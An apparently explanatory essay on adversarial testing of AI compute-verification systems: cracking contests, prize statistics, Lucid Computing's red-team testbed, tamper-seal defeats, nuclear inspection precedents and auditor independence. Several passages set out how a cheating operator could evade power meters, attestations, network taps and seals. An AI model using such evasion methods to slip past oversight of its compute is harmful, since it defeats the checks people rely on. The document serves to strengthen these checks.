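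Felten's team withdrew the paper from the workshop and presented the work that August at another conference. Felten called this a partial victory, IT World Canada reported. SDMI learned that its watermarks were weak. It had designed the challenge so that it could decide whether the public heard about the results, but the legal threat drew far more attention to them.

A governance organisation may have good reasons to delay publication while someone repairs a flaw. Before entrants start, it should still tell them how long the delay will be and promise not to sue them for publishing afterwards. Otherwise, the researchers who care most about publishing will stay away, including most of the academics who broke the commercial TEEs.

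Swiss Post's 2019 public test of its new internet voting system left out the most important attacker. For four weeks in February and March, Swiss Post invited the public to attack the system and offered up to 50,000 francs for changing votes undetected. About 3,200 people registered. Swiss Post confirmed 16 findings, all in its lowest category, and reported that nobody had manipulated the votes.

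People reading the source code, which Swiss Post had released separately from the contest, found the serious flaws. To keep ballots secret, the system shuffled the encrypted votes and then produced a mathematical proof that it had not changed any. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed that whoever ran the shuffling could change votes and still produce a proof that passed. They later found related flaws, one of which affected a version that several cantons had already used. Swiss Post withdrew the system before the votes in May.

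Swiss Post replied to the first finding that an attacker would need control of the company's secured computers and help from insiders. That was true, but the proof existed so that voters would not have to trust the people running those computers. Contest entrants attacked from outside and could not act as a dishonest operator. A verification challenge would repeat this mistake if it asked the public to break into a data centre's network, because the prover already has administrator access.

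Mistakes in running a contest can also produce a misleading result. In October 2026 the security researcher James Pavur put a bitcoin key on a vulnerable server and invited people to steal it, to test whether attackers could exploit a newly discovered flaw in PHP, a common web language. Someone broke in within a day. Cybernews' *Researcher hacks into "Steal My Bitcoin" server in PHP security test* reports that Pavur had stored the wrong key, so the winner could not collect the prize. The server also appears to have had a vulnerable page for only about three hours before the break-in. Pavur checked his logs and paid the winner himself.

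If the winner had been less persistent, the server might have seemed secure for weeks. An organiser can guard against this by planting a known flaw in a copy of the target and asking a colleague to claim the prize, since a failure would mean the test is broken.

The opposite error is to pay for an attack that didn't work as claimed. In April 2026 Project Eleven, a company that sells protection against future quantum computers, awarded one bitcoin to a researcher who said he had used a quantum computer to recover a small encryption key. The key was 15 bits long, so it had only 32,768 possible values. Independent programmers replaced the quantum computer's output with random numbers and still recovered the key, according to Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator*. Project Eleven had written the rules and picked the judges, and it stood to gain from public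 alarm about quantum attacks.

A comparison with doing nothing would have exposed the problem before the award. Judges of a verification challenge should likewise check that a winning attack does better than no attack. For example, if an entrant hides AI training from a power meter in 5% of measurement periods, but the detector already misses 5% of undisguised training, the disguise has made no difference.

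### How much an unclaimed prize proves

In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier argued that a product that survives a contest is not obviously more trustworthy than one that never had a contest. Organisers often give entrants less information than a real attacker would have. They don't control who takes part, so they can't know whether anyone competent tried. Prizes also tend to be small compared with what experts charge for their time.

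Muench described his winning entry as a multi-month project with many dead ends. At a consulting rate of $150 an hour, three months of full-time work would cost about $75,000, nearly four times the prize, with no guarantee of winning.

But Raspberry Pi's contest found flaws that had reached customers despite an earlier audit. The company published detailed documentation, supplied cheap targets and hired a professional team to work in parallel. Schneier's objection is convincing when a company advertises an unclaimed prize as proof of security, but it is much weaker against a contest meant to find flaws, because a working attack is good evidence no matter why the attacker took part.

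Statistics can put a limit on what silence proves. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *N* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *N* failures, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If all 30 attempts fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 10%. It takes about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

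Those numbers are less reassuring than they look for a popular contest, because attempts are difficult to count. After the first month of the RP2350 challenge, an organiser who counted each of the 30,000 conference badges as a failed attempt would have put the success rate below 0.01%. Less than four months later there were four winners. Most people with a badge had never tried, and some of those who did try needed more time. FETT's 580 entrants can't be counted as 580 equal attempts either, since one person may have found six of the ten flaws.

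Entrants also share habits. If they all read the same conference papers and own the same equipment, their attempts are no longer independent, and the formula doesn't hold. They can all overlook the same method, which can then defeat the target even after hundreds of other attempts have failed.

A state trying to cheat can make many attempts and needs only one method that works. Suppose a contest showed that a skilled team has at most a 0.5% chance of success. If a state had 100 such teams working independently, the chance that at least one would succeed could still be as high as 39%. The 3/*N* limit therefore applies only to people like the entrants, and an organiser who quotes it should say who the entrants were and what they had to work with.

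### What duplicate reports reveal

When two people report the same flaw, a bounty programme usually pays the first reporter and closes the second report. The duplicate still helps to estimate how many flaws nobody has found, using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The capture–recapture formula, *ab*/*m*, gave the rough estimate for the two WhatsApp audits.

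Suppose finder A reports 12 flaws and finder B reports 10, with 6 in common. B found 6 of A's 12, so B seems to find about half of the flaws that exist. If B's 10 flaws are half of the total, there are about 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, which leaves about four unknown.

The estimate assumes that the two finders worked independently, that every flaw was equally easy to find, that both finders searched the whole target, and that nobody repaired or added anything between the two searches. With numbers this small, a single decision about whether two reports describe the same flaw can change the estimate a lot. The estimated total would be 24 with five flaws in common and about 17 with seven.

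Easy flaws that both finders report make the estimate too low. It can also be too high if A specialises in firmware and B in physical attacks, because their findings may overlap little even when each has found nearly everything in their own field.

The five successful attacks on the RP2350 used five different weaknesses. The formula can't estimate the total number of weaknesses because it divides by the overlap, which is zero here, but the lack of overlap suggests that more flaws remained. (Entrants could also stop after one working attack, which reduces the overlap.) Donjon's later success is consistent with more flaws having remained, unless it used a weakness that was already known.

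A bounty that rewards only the first report of a flaw discourages people from submitting suspected duplicates. An organiser who wants to know which flaws are found more than once could pay a small fixed amount for duplicates that arrive before the flaw becomes public, or ask two teams to search separately and compare their lists at the end.

### Prize money and the age of a programme

Higher rewards seem to bring in only slightly more reports. In *Hacking for Good* (2021), Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng studied programmes on HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for others. They estimated that a 1% increase in rewards produced only 0.1% to 0.2% more valid reports at the median. At that rate, doubling the reward would bring in about 7% to 15% more. Sridhar and Ng inferred that researchers have motives besides money, which could include reputation, learning and enjoyment.

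That estimate comes largely from ordinary software, where a laptop may be all a researcher needs. Money could matter more for hardware, since a $500 reward won't attract anyone who first has to spend $5,000 on equipment. The RP2350 results can't show whether it does, because Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and added almost four months at the same time. Muench's account suggests that the extra time mattered a good deal. One reader commented that the second challenge's bounty was far too low for people with the necessary skills.

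Sridhar and Ng also found that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they get older. Thomas Maillart and colleagues had suggested a reason in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), a study of 35 HackerOne programmes. Researchers find the easy flaws first, and each further one takes more work, so they have a strong incentive to move on to a newly launched programme. A falling number of reports might therefore mean that the product is improving or that researchers have lost interest. An organiser can bring researchers back by changing the target, as Raspberry Pi did when it removed a defence.

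Some contests pay far more. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, competitors earned nearly $1.3 million for 47 previously unknown flaws, an average of about $28,000 each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026). The largest awards were $200,000. The targets included AI coding tools and several NVIDIA software products. Vendors then had 90 days to release fixes before the organiser published the details. The event shows that skilled people will attack AI infrastructure for prizes of this size, though it did not test NVIDIA's attestation or location checks.

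The reward for finding a flaw in a verification system also competes with what a cheater would pay for it. The 10,000 chips in the earlier location example cost $300 million, so a smuggling network could offer many times a $20,000 prize, and the organiser couldn't realistically match it. A bounty works mainly on people who would rather report a flaw openly than sell it. For them, the organiser's reputation for paying promptly and allowing publication may matter more than another $10,000.

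### From building to breaking in AI governance

AI governance groups have borrowed the contest format to build tools. From 30 January to 1 February 2026, the non-profit Apart Research held a hackathon, *The Technical AI Governance Challenge*, with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the startup Lucid Computing. Apart Research expected more than 500 participants worldwide. The five tracks were hardware verification, privacy-preserving proofs, computing thresholds, international coordination and the detection of dangerous research. They shared a prize pool of $2,000, or at most $4 per expected participant.

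According to the invitation, verification mechanisms "exist and work", but practical tools for using them at scale were missing. That is more optimistic than Baker and colleagues, who found that many of the technologies were unbuilt or untested. This optimism also explains the choice of tasks, since people who believe a mechanism works will want to build on it. Entrants were to submit tools, monitoring systems, compliance frameworks or research. Someone could perhaps have entered an attack as research, but the organizers didn't request attacks in any of the tracks.

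The money was probably a minor attraction. Apart Research also offered $400 in computing credits per team and a faster route to interviews and fellowships, including for hardware security jobs at Lucid. These incentives suit students and engineers who want to enter the field, but would do less to attract an established hardware specialist. A weekend is also too short for attacks like those on the RP2350, which took months.

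A weekend could be enough to attack a design on paper or in simulation. The power detector that Kimpson and colleagues built would be a good target, because entrants would need only computers. The organiser could publish the detector and a simulator, and ask for training schedules that escape detection over a full day. The score would count how often a schedule escaped and how much extra computing it required, since a schedule that triples the computing needed for training may not be worth using.

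The researchers' best disguise, which hid training in many short windows but seldom for a full day, would provide a baseline. An entrant who escaped detection more often and with less overhead would have found something the designers missed. The organiser could first run the known disguise through the scoring system to check that it reproduced the published result.

A win would have to be repeated on a real power supply before anyone redesigned the meter, because the simulator might omit something that would reveal the disguise. If nobody won, the organiser would learn little about a real data centre, where the prover could also tamper with the meter or smooth the load with batteries. Testing those methods requires racks of equipment and permission to interfere with that equipment.

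## Adversarial trials of complete verification systems

Nobody appears to have published results from a trial in which a red team tried to cheat a complete AI verification system on working machines. Lucid Computing announced such a trial in summer 2026. Earlier tests in nuclear arms control show what these trials can find.

### Two servers in a research cluster

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed inside an unnamed government-funded research institute. The institute runs computing clusters and has agreed to let Lucid install verification equipment where it can monitor live work. Lucid plans to fit the equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, and to have a red team attack three claims. The project is due to last 18 months.

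Amodo wrote that Lucid was already operating the testbed. But in its own post, Lucid asks readers which claims are most urgent, which suggests the project was just starting. No results seem to have come out since, which isn't surprising this early.

| Claim | Evidence | What a red team might try |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | An identity tied to the server's hardware | Substituting firmware or moving the chips |
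| How they are used | A list of declared jobs, checked against power and network readings | False power readings or hidden traffic |
| Which model is loaded | Attestations from TEEs | A forged attestation |

Each server gets a control board that starts before everything else. It checks the firmware of the other components, gives the server its identity and signs the power readings. A programmable network card and a second device limit the server's traffic and record measurements of that traffic, but not its contents. Another computer in the cluster, called the Assurance Node, compares all this evidence with the operator's signed list of jobs. It issues a receipt that includes a hash of the previous one, so if anyone alters an old receipt, it will no longer match the hash in the next.

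Lucid wants the layers to overlap so that defeating one is not enough. A prover who forged a TEE attestation, as researchers have already done with commercial TEEs, would still have to explain the power and network readings. But the layers are not fully independent. The same control board identifies the server and signs the power readings, so a red team that took over the board could falsify both the server's identity and the readings. The Assurance Node also sits inside the prover's building, and someone who controlled it might be able to issue a clean receipt regardless of what the other devices reported.

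### What counts as passing

Lucid has set four acceptance targets. The system's estimate of the chips' computing, based on their power use, must be within 10% of H100 benchmarks. The system must also detect unauthorised movement of the GPUs and network traffic above an approved limit. Finally, Lucid must fix every CVE rated high or critical that is found during the tests.

Only the power target has a number, and how much a prover could hide within it depends on whether the errors are random or all in the same direction. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have 12,500 servers like these. If each server's estimate were typically off by 10% in a random direction, most of the errors would cancel, leaving the total off by about 0.1%. But if every estimate were 10% too low for the same reason, a prover could hide the work of about 10,000 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would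 take about 28 hours to reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

The institute can't tell clearly from two servers of the same model which of their errors thousands of others would share. It could still learn something by letting the red team choose the workloads. A prover would look for work that makes the meter's estimate come out low, and benchmarks don't include work chosen for that purpose.

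The location target doesn't include a detection rate. If the red team moved GPUs ten times and the system detected every move, the chance of missing a move could still be as high as 26%. The same formula limits what we can conclude from an unclaimed prize.

Whether a system catches someone copying a model out over the network depends on the approved traffic limit. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so someone could copy it out of the building in about 39 hours at one megabyte a second. If the limit were two megabytes a second, the system could fully meet its target and still miss the copying.

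A weak red team makes the target for fixing flaws easier to meet. The target also relies on ratings that don't suit a verifier. Intel and AMD planned no CVEs for the attacks on server memory described earlier, so the red team could use one of them to forge an attestation without adding to the list of flaws Lucid has to fix. Lucid couldn't fix the weakness anyway, because it is in the processor. It would be better to count every method that gets a false claim accepted, whatever its rating, and publish the ones nobody can repair.

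None of the four targets limits false alarms, though the live workloads should make them easy to record.

### Separating the builder from the breaker

Lucid Computing builds and repairs the system, while the institute has technical authority over the attacks. Lucid does not review the test plan in advance, so it can't tune its equipment to the tests or talk the red team out of inconvenient attacks. The publication terms, which cover negative results, must be agreed before testing begins. This is much better than the music industry's watermark challenge, where the organiser tried to control publication after the results were in.

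Holding the trial inside the institute should also let the red team get the access of a dishonest operator, because the institute runs the cluster. Swiss Post's public contest did not include that kind of attacker. The institute may still be reluctant to risk its users' work, which could rule out destructive attacks on the two servers, though spare machines would help.

Lucid still has a good deal of influence. It chose the claims and the equipment, and it published the acceptance targets and a list of what the red team would attack. It is also developing products for location checks and power measurement, both of which are being tested, so it gains if they do well. The institute could report every result honestly and still leave out a more damaging question that falls outside Lucid's claims. However, Lucid says the claims are the part it most wants outsiders to challenge, and it designed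 the testbed so that others can substitute their own.

Outsiders would find it easier to trust the separation if they could check it. The institute could publish a hash of its test plan before the tests and the plan itself afterwards, to show that nobody had changed it. Lucid and the institute could also publish the disclosure terms now, since the announcement omits how long Lucid may delay a result while it repairs a flaw and who decides which details are too sensitive to release.

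### From sixteen chips to a hundred thousand

Lucid writes that if its architecture withstands the red team, it will be ready to be developed into a reference design and scaled up. This claims too much for a trial of two servers. Lucid is more careful in its caveats, where it says that scaling to 100,000 chips is unsolved, that the system can't detect undeclared computing, and that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

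Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of chips running for several months. Lucid's sixteen chips, at 10^15 operations a second each, would do about 7.6 × 10^23 operations if they ran at full speed for the whole 18 months, which is still below the 10^24 limit. The red team therefore can't commit a full-sized violation, and will have to judge from a small one whether the system would detect a large one.

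Some problems hardly arise with two servers. Only one pair could have a hidden connection, compared with about 78 million pairs among 12,500 servers. An inspector can examine both of Lucid's servers closely, but would have to rely on random samples in a large data centre. Two servers may also not produce the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues' power detector relies on.

The trial also can't establish much about the false-alarm rate. Two servers running for 18 months add up to three server-years. Even if no false alarms occurred in that time, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate would still be about one per server per year. At that rate, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have about 34 false alarms a day.

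An adversarial trial can show what causes false alarms, which may be useful at this stage. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which drafts a system for rival states, notes that a hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The verifier can't tell which from the mismatch alone. If it treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will collapse, but if it dismisses too many, cheating becomes safer. A reader of the draft argued that a prover could hide violations among the false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms.

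Trials during live operation expose a verification system to ordinary faults. Technicians replace cables, users submit jobs that don't match their descriptions, and servers restart at inconvenient times. An engineer might leave a device in its test settings, or connect a cable so that it bypasses a network tap, in which case the tap would report nothing useful even if it worked perfectly in a laboratory. A red team can look for mistakes like these before it tries anything more expensive.

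### Tests of single components

Lucid's account of Amodo's situation report on verification based on recomputation suggests that few systems are ready for a trial like this. Lucid reports significant progress on the algorithms, but Amodo graded four practical matters "not on track": securing the servers that do the recomputation, reporting the results, making sure network taps are properly installed, and physical security and audits. Red-teaming of recomputation had not started.

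Amodo has a stake in how governments read these grades. Its head, writing as tomsmilton, admits to "talking our own book" in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. The low grades are still plausible, given how small the field is. He estimates that about 15 engineers work on it full time worldwide and that fewer than three projects have more than five full-time staff. He also estimates that total spending on the technical work has been under £15 million and might be as low as £5 million.

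Amodo's pilot in Sheffield uses a rack of NVIDIA H200s to combine network taps with DiFR, a method for comparing a model's outputs with a rerun. Its head has proposed that Britain's AI Security Institute review the pilot and perhaps try to disguise training as inference. The attempt would be a useful test of the AI part of the system, and he says it could go ahead without funding any outside group. So far this is only a proposal in an essay. He also wants the institute to start its own verification team, which could give it designs of its own to defend.

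Amodo's *Memory Wipes* shows what engineers can learn from testing one component. A verifier might ask a prover to erase a machine's memory so that no secret model or training data remains. To prove it has done this, the prover fills the memory with numbers calculated from a seed supplied by the verifier. Each number depends on earlier ones, so it can't be produced without calculating those first. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows only a short time for each answer.

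An honest prover reads the number from memory, while a cheating prover that stored something else there has to recalculate it. In Amodo's set-up, recalculating takes at least 65,536 steps, and the processor it tested can do about 40,900 in the millisecond allowed. Hardware about 60% faster could finish in time. Amodo considers a millisecond generous, because reading memory and crossing a data-centre network take far less, and a shorter limit would leave a wider margin.

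The test also produced some surprises. Filling 130 gigabytes of memory in one piece would have taken about 61 hours, because the method has to calculate roughly 2,000 numbers for each one it keeps. Splitting the memory into smaller pieces brought the estimate for a much larger machine, one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system, down to 43 minutes. That leaves out the disks. The disk Amodo tried could supposedly write 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed to between 70 and 180 after the first 12 gigabytes. Wiping a whole tray could therefore take more than 24 hours. (Amodo had to correct its first set of results, which had left out part of the security requirement.)

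The prover cooperated in these experiments. An uncooperative prover might move data to another machine during the wipe, so all memory has to be wiped at once. That includes the memory in network switches, which Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe. A red team in a real cluster could try to hide data in a device that the verifier had forgotten to list. Such a trial would also show how often an operator would accept a day without its machines.

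Researchers can test for some practical problems without AI chips. In its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid Computing offers them free use of a caged area in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish their results. The cage has one cabinet, and Lucid does not guarantee GPUs, but researchers can still test cable routes, access rules and maintenance visits. Problems with any of these can spoil an installation before anyone attacks its cryptography.

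### Seals and the people who inspect them

A sealed AI server is only secure if inspectors can tell when someone has opened it. Nuclear security specialists have tested this kind of detection more thoroughly than almost any other part of a verification system. Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team, at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne, looked for ways to open tamper-indicating seals and then close or replace them without inspectors detecting it during the usual inspection.

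In its best-known results, the team reported defeating all 244 kinds of seal it studied. One practised person could defeat the median seal in about 43 seconds, using tools and supplies that cost about $5. Working out the attack beforehand typically took about 12 minutes. Expensive electronic seals were not reliably better than cheap ones.

These were laboratory tests, and many of the seals were ordinary commercial products for cargo or equipment. The enclosures proposed for AI chips are more ambitious. But a designer who used commercial seals to save money might delay an attacker very little. In the earlier example, a prover with 1,250 servers needed about 313 hours to extract a key from every server. Opening a seal on each one, at 43 seconds a seal, would add only about 15 hours.

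Johnston's team also found that many of its attacks had cheap remedies, often changes to how people used the seal rather than to how it was made. An inspector who knows how a seal fails and compares it with an unused one will notice more than one who only checks that it is there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long done part of this checking at its headquarters. Inspectors remove its traditional metal seals and bring them back, and staff compare marks inside each seal with images made before it was issued.

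Suppose a prover opens 100 of its 1,250 sealed servers, and inspectors examine a random tenth of the total. If they recognise half of the opened seals they see, they have about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only one in twenty, the chance falls to about 39%. The seal and the sampling plan are the same in both cases, so the verifier can't learn which figure to expect from a trial that leaves out the inspectors.

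To measure this, the red team could open some of the seals without telling the inspectors how many. The inspectors should work under realistic conditions, with a schedule to keep and a host who tries to rush them. The Supermicro case suggests adding some false labels and a stranger who offers help and claims to work for the company's lawyers.

### Real warheads and decoys

In 1967, the United States ran a trial of this kind with nuclear weapons, called Field Test 34 (FT-34). Inspectors watched the dismantling of weapons at American plants and had to tell real warheads from decoys. The organisers gave different teams different levels of access. More access made the decoys easier to identify but also exposed more classified information about how the weapons worked.

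AI agreements face the same trade-off between detection and secrecy, and FT-34 is a good model for measuring it. An organiser could give one team of verifiers only power readings, another both power and network readings, and a third attestations as well. Each team would monitor a mixture of honest and dishonest work and try to tell them apart. Afterwards, the teams would also infer what they could about the prover's models and customers. Both sides could then see how much each extra type of evidence improves detection and how much confidential information it reveals.

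Trials need honest sessions to measure how often the verifier makes false accusations. In a test with 20 honest and 20 dishonest sessions, a team that alleged cheating every time would catch every cheat but be useless. Suppose another team caught 18 of the cheats and wrongly accused two honest provers. With the same error rates in real use, if only one session in a hundred involved cheating, about 8% of that team's accusations would be correct. The verifier would need a second, more accurate check before accusing anyone.

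FT-34 was an American exercise, so it couldn't show how a foreign government would behave. According to tomsmilton, Britain ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites around 1988 to 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing confidential data. He suggests doing the same at British data centres. A government can start such an exercise without an agreement or a foreign partner, and go into negotiations knowing how much access it could safely offer.

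In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from two rival countries, the United States and the Soviet Union, each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to compare methods for checking a limit on the size of tests. In 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed verification terms. Amodo and its head cite the experiment as a model for AI verification.

It is a better precedent for joint measurement than for joint red-teaming, because neither side was trying to hide an explosion or fake its size. Two rival states could run a similar test on a small AI cluster to see whether they trust each other's taps and meters. They might be less willing to attack the system together, since each would show the other how it would cheat. They could instead give separate red teams identical copies of the equipment and agree beforehand how much each team must report.

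### How the IAEA tests its equipment

The IAEA checks that states don't divert nuclear technology to military use. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the agency's methods with what AI governance needs. Before inspectors rely on a new seal, camera or detector, the agency tests whether it works in the field and arranges a vulnerability assessment, in which specialists look for ways to defeat it. Member states often provide the specialists and laboratories.

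Equipment can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. A camera might run for years in a hot, dusty plant without a fault and still accept a false picture, while one that is very hard to fool might break down so often that inspectors stop worrying about gaps in the recording. AI verification equipment needs both tests, and they should probably be repeated after any important firmware change.

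The agency generally keeps the details of these assessments confidential, while Lucid has promised to publish. Each policy suits the equipment. The agency's devices are in use at working nuclear plants, and a published weakness might help a state cheat before inspectors could replace them. Nobody yet relies on Lucid's two servers, so publishing their flaws puts little at risk and could help other designers avoid the same mistakes.

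That balance will change once states install the equipment. A verifier could then publish the test method, the number of successful attacks and the class of each weakness, but hold back the details of how the attacks work until it has repaired or replaced the devices. It should give the prover the full findings immediately, because a prover who learned of a flaw later might suspect the verifier had been using it to spy.

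## Finding reviewers with no stake in the result

A reviewer has a stake if they stand to gain or lose something from the verdict, which can push them towards approving a weak system or condemning a sound one. Member states often supply the specialists who attack the IAEA's equipment to test it, and the agency inspects those same states. Other verifiers will face similar conflicts, because people usually learn to break chips, seals and networks by working for companies and governments that may care about the result.

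### What reviewers can gain or lose

A company that sells a verification mechanism wants it to pass review. Lucid Computing, for example, is developing products similar to the ones in its own testbed, although the host institute controls the attacks.

Chip makers know their products better than outsiders do, but they might have to build whatever a review approves, which gives them a reason to find fault. A government can weaken that reason by paying them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends setting up a verification project in a US Department of Energy national laboratory, with a defence contract for NVIDIA to speed up work on hardware-enabled mechanisms. NVIDIA would then earn money from a technology that its trade association has criticised as untested.

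Reviewers' beliefs can bias a review even when they have no financial stake in the result. Someone who thinks an AI treaty is urgent might accept a weak mechanism because nothing better is ready, while an opponent of export controls has a reason to call every mechanism hopeless. Few disclosure forms cover beliefs, but a reviewer's earlier writing often reveals them.

Reviewers and builders may also depend on the same funder. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms from Longview Philanthropy, which announced its funding in 2025. With so few funders, applicants soon have to return to the same ones. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, finances its grants for AI safety research with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grantmaking*.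 That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, also supports people who want to build verification systems. A researcher with a FAR.AI grant who found serious flaws in such a system might never hear a complaint, but could still worry about their next application.

Staff at a weapons laboratory or intelligence agency work for a government that may be a party to the agreement. Their superiors could order them to keep a flaw secret so that their own state can use it.

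### Whether a disinterested reviewer exists

Probably everyone with the right skills has some stake in the result. An engineer who tests payment cards may come close to having none, with no opinion about AI treaties and no customers in the AI industry. But whoever hires that engineer becomes a possible source of future work. Academics have no such client, but they need results they can publish.

A reviewer's stake in the result matters mainly when they report finding no flaws, because the value of that report depends on how hard they looked. If they report a working attack, their motives hardly matter.

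An organisation can hire reviewers with opposite stakes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a design has a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, a friendly team would find and report it 40% of the time, and a hostile team 80% of the time. The chance of a flaw then falls to about 38% if the friendly team reports nothing, and to about 17% if the hostile team reports nothing. These figures are invented, but they show why a clean report from a critic is stronger evidence than one from a supporter. A critic might exaggerate a theoretical weakness, so the organisation should ask for a demonstration, or at least let the friendly team reply.

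Other protections can help with part of the problem. Disclosing conflicts of interest lets readers discount a verdict but leaves the incentive in place. If the fee is the same whatever the reviewers find, they can't earn more from this contract by pleasing the client, though they may still hope to be hired again. A right to publish stops the client from suppressing a bad result.

### The Gujarat experiment

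The best experimental evidence on how to choose and pay outside reviewers comes from audits of factory pollution in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year study with the state's pollution regulator.

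The existing system had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

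The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not pick another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
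- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

To measure how honest ordinary auditors were, the researchers also had the colleges test some of the plants under the old system. Ordinary auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. Most of the auditors' reported readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

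The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the others about six months after the last audits. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of having their electricity cut off. The proportion of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

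Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that step separately. They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

### What carries over to security review

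Security reviewers also tend to depend on the people whose work they judge, so the main change in Gujarat should work for them too. Somebody other than the designer should choose the reviewer and pay a fee that is set in advance and covers the real work. If a company offers to attack a sealed server for less than the cost of the laboratory time, it probably doesn't plan a thorough attack.

ARIA, the British research agency that commissioned the flexHEG study, is using a similar arrangement in a £20 million cybersecurity programme. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* invites three to six teams to build security-critical software backed by machine-checked proofs, for about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. A single red team will receive £2 million to £3 million on commercial terms, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and no organisation can be both a builder and the red team. The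 red team therefore gets about as much money as each builder, and its pay comes from ARIA, which may hope that the programme succeeds, rather than from the builders.

Back-checks are harder to apply to security reviews. A second reading of a chimney's smoke shows whether the first was honest, but nobody knows how many flaws a chip has. An organiser could still ask another team to repeat part of a review, as long as the first team doesn't know which part. Suppose a team reviews 20 components but barely looks at four of them. A second team that rechecks four components at random has about a 62% chance of picking at least one of those four. The second team would then have to judge whether the first had been careless or unlucky.

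Paying reviewers for accuracy would probably do more harm than good. A bonus for matching the second team's findings would discourage unusual ideas, which are often the most valuable part of a security review. Paying for each flaw, as bug bounties do, encourages reviewers to report one problem as several.

Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified people. In the first year of the experiment, 42 certified audit firms worked in the study area, but Amodo's head estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on AI verification, and few laboratories can attack an AI server's memory connection. If only three laboratories are suitable and one advises the chip maker, drawing lots gives little protection. The parties could instead start with a longer list that includes specialists from related fields such as payment cards. Each party would strike off the names it can't accept,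 as parties to commercial arbitration sometimes do, and they would then draw lots from the rest.

Frequent rotation also wastes time when reviewers need months to understand a design. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping auditors in place for more than a year in complex settings, such as financial audits.

Changing who pays reviewers won't remove their convictions or their loyalty to a government. The auditors in the Gujarat experiment had mostly financial reasons to please the plants, and the experiment addressed those. A reviewer who wants an AI treaty to fail would still want that if paid a flat fee from a central pool.

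### Independence rules for AI auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independence rules for auditors who would check the safety and security claims of leading AI companies. Several co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI systems, so they have a stake in the demand for audits, though the rules would also restrict their employers.

Under the proposal, a lead auditor could not directly own shares in the company being audited, and everyone else on the audit would have to disclose any shares they own. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Audit firms would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, and standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

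An audit firm would also have to limit how much of its income comes from any one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because there are so few leading AI companies. The same problem would arise with hardware, where a specialist laboratory that earns $1 million a year would exceed both limits by accepting one $200,000 review. A large security company could easily stay below both while selling other services to chip makers, so income from one client can't be the only test.

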